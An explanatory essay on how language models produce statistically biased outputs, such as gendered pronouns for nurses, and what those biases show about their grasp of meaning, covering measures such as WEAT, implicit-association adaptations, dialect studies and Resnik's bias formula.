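# Statistical bias in language model outputs and what it shows about their grasp of meaning

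## What language models compute and what it would be for them to grasp meaning

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The outputs of these models show statistical biases, which are regular departures from a stated standard. For example, the models repeat stereotypes about groups of people, favour common wordings over rare ones, and may choose an answer to a multiple-choice question because of its place in the list. For about a decade, researchers have treated these biases as evidence about whether language models have any grasp of what words mean.

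In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had two chatbots from April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite short texts as journalism or comedy. When a text gave no clue to the gender of the person it described, the rewrite often added a gendered pronoun. If the noun for that person carried a gender stereotype, the pronoun matched it, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor.

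Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from outputs like this. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, compares three statements about nurses: that they work in healthcare, that they probably wear blue on the job, and that they would probably wear a dress to a formal event. Only the first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true at present, and acting on the third would be unfair in many settings. Resnik argues that language models have no basis for telling the three apart, because "nurse" appears near "hospital" and near "she" in the same observable way. This argument traces harmful bias to the lack of a distinction between meaning and association. Others go further and doubt that the output has any meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) describes readers of machine text as prone to "impute meaning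 where there is none".

Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 blog post, describes work by Arvind Narayanan, Aylin Caliskan and Joanna Bryson in which a program that had learned only from text reproduced human associations, from the pleasantness of flowers to gender stereotypes about careers. The post concludes that "bias is meaning", and that removing the bias necessarily damages the meaning. In a comment, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III accepted the data but objected that "female" is associated with "nurse" without being part of its definition. Bryson conceded that the slogan might go too far, but defended the idea behind it, that the meaning of a term is just the set of expectations one has for its use.

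Millière and Buckner (2026) take a more cautious position in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion. A system can perform well by using shallow tricks, and it can perform badly for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. On this view, a stray "she" is weak evidence about a model's grasp of meaning until we know what produced it.

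### From a stretch of text to a next word

The network inside a language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Tokens may be whole words or pieces of words, but we treat them as words here for simplicity. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose the text so far is "I asked the nurse a question, and", and only four words can come next. The network might give "she" a score of 2.5, "he" 1.4, "they" 1.1 and "the" 0 (these numbers are invented). Raising the constant *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. To write a whole sentence, the program picks one word, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

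The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a collection of text, often trillions of words long, and at each point compare its probabilities with the word that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. In the example, the penalty is 0.51 if the next word is "she" and 1.61 if it is "he". After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the penalty.

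Suppose that, in the training text, openings of this sort continue with "she" six times in ten, with "he" twice in ten, and with the other two words in the remaining cases, in the proportions above. The lowest possible average penalty is then about 1.06, which a network gets by giving the four words probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. A network that gave each word a probability of 0.25 would have an average penalty of 1.39, and training would push it away from that even split. A good predictor therefore reproduces a lean in the text, which is what Resnik means by saying that the quality of a language model is its fidelity to the distribution of text.

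The training task shapes a network but does not fully describe what the network ends up doing. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system trained to predict words does nothing else. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Two networks that both assign 0.60 to "she" may compute that number in quite different ways.

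### Words as lists of numbers

The network has to turn a word into numbers before it can compute anything with that word. The list of numbers that stands for a word or passage is called an embedding. Each embedding can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The smaller the angle between two points, seen from the origin, the more similarly the network treats the words.

The idea behind embeddings is older than the networks that use them. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, and J. R. Firth summed this up as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." This distributional hypothesis holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Early embedding programs applied it by learning to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. Words with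 similar neighbours ended up close together in the resulting space, although no one had labelled which words were alike. The space also supported a rough arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

The space also encodes many associations that no dictionary would list. The Princeton researchers took fifty occupation words and measured how close each one was to words for women. From that alone, they could predict fairly accurately what share of American workers in each occupation were women. The word "nurse" appears near both "hospital" and "she", and the distributional hypothesis does not specify which of these associations belongs to the word's meaning.

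Those early programs gave each word one fixed embedding, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. Current models start with a fixed list of numbers for each word and revise it layer by layer. Attention adds information from the surrounding words, weighted by relevance. In "Tom is a nurse", the numbers for "nurse" can therefore reflect the presence of "Tom". This matters for interpreting bias because a modern network can use context to override a word's usual associations, though whether it does so in a given case has to be tested.

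### Turning the predictor into an assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests paired with good replies. In one widespread method, they then collect human rankings of alternative replies, train a separate program to predict those rankings, and adjust the model towards replies that this program scores highly. After post-training, the model's probabilities reflect the preferences of developers and raters as well as the frequencies of ordinary text.

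In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested whether post-training removes gender stereotypes about occupations such as nursing. They used OLMo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy of the network after each stage of training. They had each copy write short stories about workers in fifteen occupations and left the worker's gender open. Across all the copies, the odds that the story featured a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist. If half the stories about artists featured a woman, about 88 of every 100 stories about nurses would. Across the fifteen occupations, the odds of a woman rose at every stage of post-training, reaching 3.14 times the base model's level after the last. An assistant's use of "she" may therefore reflect both the text it was first trained on and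 its later training.

### Picking the word

The network supplies probabilities, and a separate step, sampling, picks a word from them. Developers and users control this step with a setting named temperature, which divides every score before the conversion to probabilities. With *z* for the score of a word and τ for the temperature, the probability of a word *v* is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

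where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The invented scores for the nurse sentence then give:

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| he | 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| they | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| the | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A program that always picks the most likely word would write "she" every time. The same network, with the same weights, can therefore produce "she" in 42, 60, 85 or 100 per cent of cases, depending on a setting outside the network. The OLMo 3 stories also had fewer women at higher temperatures, although that result combines all fifteen occupations.

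A single output is therefore weak evidence of a lean. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reproduces a reply from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Asked to complete the sentence about the nurse, the model gave five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". The network computed each later completion from text that included the earlier ones, so the five are not separate draws.

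This dependence on earlier words means that a small bias early in a text can affect much of what follows. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) describes a model as a tree in which every beginning of a text branches into its possible continuations, each with a probability. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for love stories about a nurse. When nothing marked the nurse's gender, the stories defaulted to a woman in a relationship with a man. Starting the story with a male nurse moved the model to another part of the tree, where same-sex couples were more common. Yet in some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner", the nurse still turned out to be a woman.

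### Linking words to words and words to things

"Understanding" is a poor term for a grasp of meaning because people disagree about what it covers, and some take it to include consciousness. Millière and Buckner (2024) prefer the term "semantic competence" for the abilities and knowledge that allow a speaker to use and interpret the meanings of expressions in a language.

In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, the philosopher Diego Marconi (1995) divides lexical competence into two parts. Inferential competence is knowledge of how words relate to other words. People use it to give a definition, find a synonym, or conclude from "Kim is a nurse" that Kim works in healthcare. Referential competence is knowledge of how words relate to the world through perception. People use it when they call a horse "horse", or look into a drawer and say whether it contains any spoons.

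People can be better at one of these abilities than the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, a zoologist can usually draw more conclusions from the word "manatee" than a layperson can, but someone who has spent a lifetime among manatees may be better than a bookish scientist at applying the word to the animal. Brain damage can make the difference larger. Some patients lose the ability to name things but can still reason with the words, and others show the reverse pattern. *The computational modeling of lexical competence* (2018) cites this double dissociation, together with brain imaging, as a sign that partly different brain regions support the two abilities.

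The distinction between inferential and referential competence is useful for language models because their training favours the inferential side. Text contains plenty of evidence about how words relate to one another, but a model trained only on text has never been shown a nurse. Such a model could be strong on inference and still have no referential competence in Marconi's sense, which requires perception. Models that accept pictures, as OpenAI's GPT-4V did in 2023, can at least attempt the naming tasks.

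The stereotype about nurses can affect either the inferences a system draws with the word "nurse" or how it applies the word. A system that treats "Kim is a nurse, so Kim is a woman" as being as secure as "Kim is a nurse, so Kim works in healthcare" has a faulty inferential link between "nurse" and "woman". A system that labels a picture of a man in scrubs "doctor" and a picture of a woman in the same scrubs "nurse" misapplies the word "nurse", though it might still define it correctly.

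### Three claims about meaning

"The model grasps meaning" can stand for at least three claims, and writers on bias often slide from one to another:

- **The output has a meaning.** The sentence that the program produced means something in English.
- **An internal state represents something.** Some pattern of activity in the network carries information, for instance about the nurse's gender; the network uses that information; and the pattern can be wrong.
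- **The system is semantically competent.** It has the abilities, inferential or referential, that go with knowing the word "nurse".

The claim about output is usually read as the least demanding. Millière and Buckner think it hardly controversial that the sentences have conventional meaning, the meaning a sentence has in a language no matter who produces it. There is a lively dispute about whether they also have the kind of meaning that consists in what a speaker intends to get across. It is also open to dispute whether the sentences would mean anything without people to read them.

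Suppose a model is given the text "Tom was the only nurse on the ward that night. I asked the nurse a question, and" and continues with "she answered it patiently". The continuation gets Tom's gender wrong, which it could do only because "she" has its usual English meaning. The error therefore does not show that the output lacks meaning.

It is harder to say what the error shows about the inside of the network, because two different processes could have produced the same word. Perhaps some internal state marked the nurse as a woman and the network relied on it. In that case the network misrepresented Tom, which it could do only if it represented the nurse's gender at all. Or perhaps no internal state tracked anyone's gender, and the network produced "she" because that word so often follows "nurse".

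The slip also doesn't rule out competence, since a tired human writer could make it too. It would be stronger evidence against competence if the model kept making it under varied wordings, or treated "male nurse" as a contradiction. Even then, only one link among many would be faulty, and the links from "nurse" to "patient" and "hospital" could be correct.

Evidence that a model's output lacks meaning can be just as limited in what it shows about the model. At a high enough temperature, almost any model will produce word salad. The string may mean nothing, but the same network continues the sentence sensibly at a lower temperature. The temperature does not change whatever abilities the network had, or whatever it represented, when it computed the probabilities for the first word.

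In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge list that its programmers wrote in advance. If the list contains "The nurse said she would be back soon", the machine can produce that meaningful sentence, but most philosophers would still deny that the machine has any intelligence. Language models differ from this machine because they produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. But the example shows why a meaningful output doesn't prove competence.

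The three claims have some bearing on one another. Most people who credit a system with competence expect it to have internal states that explain that competence. If a thorough search found none that carried information about what words mean, this would be serious evidence against competence, much stronger than a mistaken pronoun.

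## Deciding what the output is biased against

Suppose users ask a chatbot a thousand times to write a short story about a nurse, and 960 of the stories feature a woman. Whether this is a bias, and how large a one, depends on the standard of comparison. People who call such output biased usually have one of four standards in mind: the text the model learned from, the world, the request, or a moral or legal norm.

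### One pronoun, four standards

Suppose 96 per cent of the nurses a chatbot describes are women. It has copied its training text if the proportion there is also 96 per cent, but exaggerated if it is only 80 per cent. Models do exaggerate. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, cite a 2017 experiment with a collection of images in which cooking was over 33 per cent more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on those images widened the gap to 68 per cent.

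Whether output counts as biased also depends on which text it is compared with and what is counted in that text. Gadhia and colleagues examined the roughly 2.1 million pairs of requests and replies used in the first stage of OLMo 3's post-training. Words for women were 7.7 per cent more frequent than words for men, but for most of the fifteen occupations studied, most mentions were of men. Training on these pairs more than doubled the odds that a story by the model featured a woman, which moved the stories away from the occupational pattern in the training text.

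Official figures can be used to compare the output with the world. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, puts the share of women among registered nurses at 87.3 per cent in 2025, so the chatbot's 96 per cent is 8.7 points too high. But "nurse" also covers nurse practitioners, of whom 90.5 per cent were women, and licensed practical and vocational nurses, of whom 89.9 per cent were women. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Workforce Fact Sheet* gives a different count, in which men made up 10.4 per cent of nurses in 2024. These figures may not hold outside the United States. How well a model matches a country's figures can also depend on the task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models follow those patterns when asked about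 them, but lean male when they generate media in local languages.

The request for a story about a nurse leaves the gender open, so all thousand stories comply with it. If the request had named the nurse Tom, stories about a female nurse would not comply. In German, the grammar alone can specify the gender, since "der Krankenpfleger" is a male nurse and "die Krankenpflegerin" a female one. *GRUFF* (2026), a study of pronouns in German, measured how often models tie a particular pronoun to an occupation even though the article and noun call for another. A model that does so has departed from its input, regardless of the share of men and women in the occupation.

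Moral and legal norms are harder to establish. If stories should show men and women in equal numbers, the chatbot is 46 points off, but some people may think fiction can reflect real life. There is less room for disagreement if a hospital uses the same association to screen job applicants and Tom loses an interview because he is a man. Accuracy is not always a defence. In Resnik's example, a party guest should not assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support the guess.

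A chatbot that featured women in 87.3 per cent of its stories about nurses would match the official count for registered nurses and comply with the open request. It might still exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training text. It would also fail a demand for equal numbers, because no single percentage can match both the workforce and an even split.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Statisticians have an exact definition that covers one of these cases. An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate from data. Its bias is the average estimate it would give over many repetitions, minus the true value:

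$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta) = E[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

If we treat the chatbot's stories as an estimate of the share of women among American registered nurses, the bias is 0.96 − 0.873 = 0.087. One batch of twenty stories might contain eighteen women and another twenty. This variation is separate from the bias, which is the gap that remains after averaging over many batches.

An estimator can be biased in this sense and still be right more often than an unbiased one. For example, if 87.3 per cent of nurses are women, guessing "woman" for every nurse is right 87.3 per cent of the time but overstates the share of women by 12.7 points. Guessing "woman" at random 87.3 per cent of the time, and "man" otherwise, reproduces the true share on average but is right only 77.8 per cent of the time. Even with the world as the standard, one still has to say whether the aim is to match the overall proportions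 or to guess correctly for as many individuals as possible.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias more broadly, as a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness", and Rudolph and colleagues adopt his account. The statistician's definition is the special case in which the norm is accuracy. Sina Fazelpour and David Danks similarly hold that an algorithm can be statistically, morally or socially biased, depending on the standard one applies. Because the norm must be genuine, a difference between a model's output and some distribution is bias in Kelly's sense only if the output ought to have matched that distribution. Fidelity to the training text is a norm for the engineer who trains a predictor, but it is much less clear why it should be one for the reader of a story.

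On a rival account from Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson, bias is whatever takes us from limited evidence to a conclusion that goes beyond it. Bias is then a precondition of knowledge and need not be a fault. Rudolph and colleagues object that good science would then count as biased. A chemist who melts one sample of bismuth can conclude that all bismuth melts at 271 °C, because chemical elements are uniform in this respect. The chemist would not draw the same conclusion from one sample of wax, because "wax" names various mixtures. On a simple version of Johnson's account, treating the two differently would be a bias about bismuth, which seems wrong. Rudolph and colleagues think the objection also applies to her more complex version.

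Rudolph and colleagues also show why accuracy cannot be the only norm. Some biased generalisations are false, such as "96 per cent of American registered nurses are women". Others, such as "most nurses are women", are true today but depend on social arrangements that could change, so one cannot safely apply them to new circumstances. Still others would stay true, but acting on them can be unfair. In the paper's example, Bob leaves Jan out of a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men. Jan may be taller than most men or an excellent player, and Bob has failed to judge her on her own merits.

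Developers therefore cannot reach a neutral, "unbiased" condition by removing enough bias. Rudolph and colleagues object to the term "de-biasing" because it suggests a goal that holds in every context and under every norm. Rios-Sialer similarly argues that diversity means something only once the people affected have said which differences matter to them. Resnik reports a stronger objection from readers of his paper, who argue that every correction replaces one set of biases with another because nobody has a "view from nowhere". He is sympathetic, and concludes that developers should state their norms openly. But the objection doesn't make claims of bias arbitrary. Calling a chatbot biased is incomplete without specifying what the output is biased against, but a specific claim can be checked. For example, anyone with the chatbot's stories and the official figures can check whether it overstates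 the share of women among American registered nurses.

### Resnik's measure of bias

Resnik's own definition does without an outside standard. He treats anything that can have biases as a function *f* that takes an input *a* and produces an output *o*, with *X* standing for its internal structure and parameters. The function has one probability distribution over outputs when it takes the input into account, and another when it ignores the input. Bias is the inverse of the difference between them:

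$$B = D\big(P_f(o \mid a; X)\,\|\,P_f(o; X)\big)^{-1}$$

The *D* stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q* it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_o P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

For each possible output, one divides its probability under *P* by its probability under *Q*, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by the probability under *P*. The sum over all outputs is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes the sum, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

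Suppose the only possible answers are "she" and "he". Ignoring the details of any particular request about a nurse, a model gives "she" a probability of 0.75 and "he" 0.25. Then the input says that the nurse is Tom, and the model moves to 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

$$0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.75} + 0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.25} \approx -0.135 + 1.268 = 1.133$$

and the bias is 1/1.133, or about 0.88. A second model, starting from the same probabilities, hardly reacts to the name and moves only to 0.70 and 0.30. Its divergence is 0.0064 and its bias about 156. If it did not react at all, the divergence would be zero and the bias infinite.

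This captures the everyday idea of prejudging a case. Resnik stresses that bias in this sense is "value-free", since prior leanings are everywhere in learning and perception and are often useful. But *B* compares a model only with itself, which gives odd results. Take a third model that reacts to "Tom" by raising "she" from 0.75 to 0.95. Its divergence is 0.144 and its bias about 6.9, far below 156, although it gets Tom's pronoun wrong more often than the model that hardly reacted. A model that keeps to its usual probabilities when the input contains nothing relevant is behaving quite reasonably, yet its bias is infinite. So *B* measures insensitivity to the input. That overlaps with departing from the request, but either can occur without the other.

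### The formula for harmful bias

To get from bias to harm, Resnik needs a norm, and he quotes a 2020 survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, which calls the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process". His refined formula compares two versions of the input. One, *r<sub>f</sub>*(*a*), is the representation of the input that the function uses. The other, *r<sub>n</sub>*(*a*), is the same representation without any information that it would be unacceptable to use, such as information about protected groups. Harmful bias is then

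$$B_h = D\big(P_f(o \mid r_f(a); X)\,\|\,P_f(o \mid r_n(a); X)\big)^{-1}$$

Consider three models that screen applications for a nursing post and either invite or reject each applicant. With all information about gender struck out, each would invite Tom with a probability of 0.60. They differ in what happens when that information is left in:

| Probability of inviting Tom, gender included | Divergence *D* | Harm by the printed formula, 1/*D* |
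|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.4 |

The harm scores are in the wrong order. The model that ignores Tom's gender gets an infinite score, and the one that all but excludes him gets the lowest. The exponent of −1 that causes this appears in both Resnik's preprint and the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025. Yet Resnik describes harmful bias as the "extent" to which the output arises from unacceptable uses of information, and that extent should rise with the divergence. The inverse was probably carried over from the formula for *B*, where the problem is that the two distributions are too close, but in the harm formula they should be close.

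A consistent measure simply drops the exponent:

$$H = D\big(P_f(o \mid r_f(a); X)\,\|\,P_f(o \mid r_n(a); X)\big)$$

The three models then score 0, 0.18 and 0.70. To judge a whole model, one would average *H* over many applicants. One would also have to look at the probabilities themselves, because *H* is positive whether the model uses Tom's gender against him or in his favour.

Whoever applies the corrected formula still has to make the hard decision of how much to strike out. Striking out the word "male" is not enough if the application also mentions a boys' school. The right choice also depends on the task. Information about gender should not affect whether Tom gets an interview, but a model needs it to choose a pronoun for him. If one struck it out there too, *H* would count correct use of the name as harm.

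*H* also doesn't capture the lean in the chatbot's stories. The request "Write a short story about a nurse" contains no information about anyone's gender, unless one counts the word "nurse". There is nothing to strike out, so the two distributions are the same and *H* is zero, even though 96 per cent of the stories feature a woman. Measuring that lean requires using an outside standard as the second distribution in the divergence. The chatbot's divergence is 0.04 when measured against the official share of 87.3 per cent and 0.53 against an even split.

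### Which departures are errors

A departure from the training text isn't necessarily an error. A novelist who has read mostly about female nurses but writes mostly about male ones has made no mistake about what "nurse" means. The same is true of a model whose stories have a different proportion of male nurses than its training text, even if an engineer has reason to be disappointed with it as a predictor.

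A mismatch between a model's output and the world is an error only when the output makes a claim about the world. A story about an invented nurse called Maria contains no false claim, however many such stories the chatbot writes. If a model outputs 99 per cent when asked what share of American registered nurses are women, that is an error, but a person could make the same error and still know what a nurse is. Such errors are evidence about whether the model understands the word only when they conflict with its meaning, as the claim that nurses do not work in healthcare would.

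Moral and legal faults are different again, because someone can use a word unfairly and still use it competently. The guest who assumes the woman in the dress is a nurse may be behaving badly, but could not make that assumption without knowing what "nurse" means.

Outputs that depart from the request are the most direct evidence about competence, because the words in the input make them wrong. Rios-Sialer found love stories, requested about a nurse "and his partner", in which the nurse turned out to be a woman. An English speaker would be expected to understand from that phrase that the nurse is a man. However, the model mishandled the word "his" and may have made no mistake about "nurse".

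## Measuring stereotypes about groups of people

The usual methods for measuring social bias in language models derive from a test that psychologists use on people. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, they press the left key for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, insects and pleasant words share a key. Most people are slower in that round, and the difference in speed measures how strongly they associate flowers with pleasantness. The same procedure measures a racial association when names common among Black and White Americans replace the flowers and insects.

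### From reaction times to angles between words

An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used the angle between words instead. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it is to *A* than to *B*:

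$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect size is the gap between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

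Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, work through a small example that compares "he" and "man" with "she" and "woman". The attribute words are "engineer" and "plumber" in set *A* and "nurse" and "librarian" in set *B*. Each target word's score is its average cosine similarity with the words in *A* minus its average with those in *B*. "He" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in *A* and 0.2 and 0.1 with those in *B*, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other scores are 0.3 for "man", −0.3 for "she" and −0.6 for "woman". The male words average 0.4 and the female words −0.45. Dividing the gap of 0.85 by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.4437, gives an effect size of about 1.92.

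An effect size of 1.92 is close to the maximum, because this measure cannot exceed 2 when the two target sets are equal in size. It would be the same if every cosine were a hundred times smaller. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, but not how strong the associations are.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a published embedding of 2.2 million words trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Names typical of European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Men's names were more closely associated with words such as "salary" and women's with words such as "wedding" (effect size 1.81). An online IAT had found the same link between gender and career in people (effect size 0.72). The IAT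 figure describes variation among people and the GloVe figure describes variation among words, so the difference doesn't show that GloVe is more than twice as biased as people are.

A score of zero on the WEAT means that both sets of target words lean equally towards the attributes. Few people would want an embedding to meet that standard for flowers and insects, but for the names it is a moral standard with practical consequences. Caliskan and colleagues point out that a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would give a review a lower score if its characters had African-American names.

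The test of fifty occupation words mentioned earlier compared the GloVe embedding with official American employment figures for 2015. Each word's association with words for women rather than men correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation, so a straight line through the data accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation between occupations. But the correlation would be just as high if the embedding exaggerated every gap by the same factor. It shows that GloVe places occupations such as nurse and plumber in roughly the right order, but not whether the distance between them is right.

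### What chance can produce

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that scores like these create false confidence. They simulated data from null models, in which the target words have no bias towards either set of attributes, and still obtained results similar to the published ones.

In the four-word example, a high score can easily arise by luck. If the four scores stay fixed and two of the words are labelled male at random, there are six possible labellings, and two of them give an effect size of 1.92 or −1.92. A nearly maximal score would therefore turn up one time in three even if the labels meant nothing. Longer lists make this much less likely. Caliskan and colleagues also guard against it with a permutation test, in which they reshuffle the words and count how often the resulting gap is larger than the observed one. Sixteen names can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, and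 for career and family, fewer than one in a thousand of these splits produced a gap as large as the real one.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the test averages each word's cosines with all the attributes before shuffling, then treats that average as an exact measurement. A word with cosines of 0.64 and 0.66 counts the same as one with cosines of 0.4 and 0.9. Discarding this spread makes the result look more certain than it is. They also fault many studies for having no control words. Words for human activities may be closer to "he" and "she" than words like "table" are, even when no stereotype is involved. When they kept every pair of words in a statistical model and added control words, the ranges of plausible values were fairly wide, and the differences between stereotyped and neutral attributes were not very large.

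This most weakens claims about a particular pair of short word lists. The occupation result is more robust because it uses fifty occupations and an outside set of figures. Caliskan and colleagues also repeated it with a different embedding, trained on Google News, and the gender associations of the occupation words in the two embeddings correlated at 0.88.

A second problem is that the scores may not predict a model's behaviour. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies have found no correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in a model's decisions. Critics have made the same complaint about measures that compare the probability a model gives to "he is good in maths" with the one it gives to "she is good in math". Caliskan and colleagues cite a similar result in humans, a 2016 experiment in which people's IAT scores did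 not predict how cooperatively they behaved. Finding out how a model treats nurses therefore requires examining what it writes about them.

### Pronouns, occupations and traits

An item in a pronoun test might read: "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late. Who was running late?" The grammar allows either answer. Researchers replace "she" with "he" and see whether the answer changes. Kotek and others used items of this kind in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) to test four models released early that year. They wrote new sentences because the models' training data probably included WinoBias, the best-known existing set.

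All four models tended to link "she" to the stereotypically female occupation and "he" to the stereotypically male one, and they exaggerated the stereotypes about women more than those about men. Kotek and her co-authors compared the answers with official employment figures and with people's beliefs about who does which job, and the answers were closer to the beliefs. This adds to the GloVe result, because a model that had only learned the composition of the workforce should have matched the official figures better.

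The models rarely pointed out that the sentences were ambiguous, but they often did so when asked. A score based only on the chosen occupation cannot distinguish a model that misses the ambiguity from one that can recognize it when asked but picks an answer anyway.

Pronoun tests reveal only associations that the researchers thought to include. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) instead had three models, ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B, list fifty characteristics for each of 87 social categories, including occupations. They sorted the answers into fourteen kinds of content, such as morality, ability, health and appearance, and compared them with earlier lists from people. Each kind of content made up nearly the same share of the models' answers as of people's, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.96.

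The models' stereotypes differed more in tone than in content. On a scale from negative to positive, the characteristics from ChatGPT averaged 0.19 and those from Mixtral 0.26, while those from the base version of Llama 3 were about neutral at −0.03. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that the safeguards in chatbots may explain the difference. If so, post-training made the stereotypes more positive without much changing what they were about.

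Their example of nurses and doctors, taken from research on people, shows why this matters for measurement. Americans rate both professions highly for warmth and competence on numerical scales, but when describing them freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. A test based on ratings would find almost no difference between the professions, and a test that only counts positive and negative words would also miss the difference in how people describe them.

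### Dialect as an indirect cue

Developers can train a model not to insult a group by name, so researchers have looked for ways to refer to a group without naming it. Hofmann and colleagues used dialect in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in *Nature*. They adapted the matched guise technique, which linguists developed around 1960. In the original version, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits.

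Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or Standardized American English and had the models predict what the writer was like. A speaker of African American English may say "he be working late" to mean "he usually works late", for example. In one version of the experiment, the texts in each pair had the same meaning, and in another their meanings differed, as they do when people write about their own lives. Only the first version can show that the dialect itself makes the difference. The second is closer to ordinary use, but a harsher judgement of the writers of the African American English texts might partly reflect the topic.

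The models' overt stereotypes, produced when they were asked directly about Black people, were mostly favourable. Their covert stereotypes, which appeared when only the dialect indicated race, were more negative than any that experimenters had recorded in people. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials they were more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death. Employment statistics could not justify the verdicts, because the moral and legal standard is that two people who say the same thing deserve the same treatment.

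The most advanced model in this experiment was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. The method is still useful because a model can learn what to say about Black people without changing how it responds to a Black person's way of writing, and any test that names the group can miss this.

### Passing the direct test and failing the indirect one

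In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to work with any chatbot. They give the model two words that stand for two groups, along with a list of other words, and tell it to write one of the two group words after each word on the list. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes in four social categories.

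The score is the share of words in the first half of the list that the model paired in line with the stereotype, plus the same share for the second half, minus 1. For example, the group words might be "Anna" and "Tom", and the list might have eight words about caring and eight about machines. A model that gives seven of the caring words to Anna and six of the machine words to Tom scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Perfect agreement with the stereotype gives 1, perfect reversal gives −1, and an even split gives 0. A model that writes "Anna" after every word also scores 0, since its pairings match the stereotype for all of the caring words and none of the machine words.

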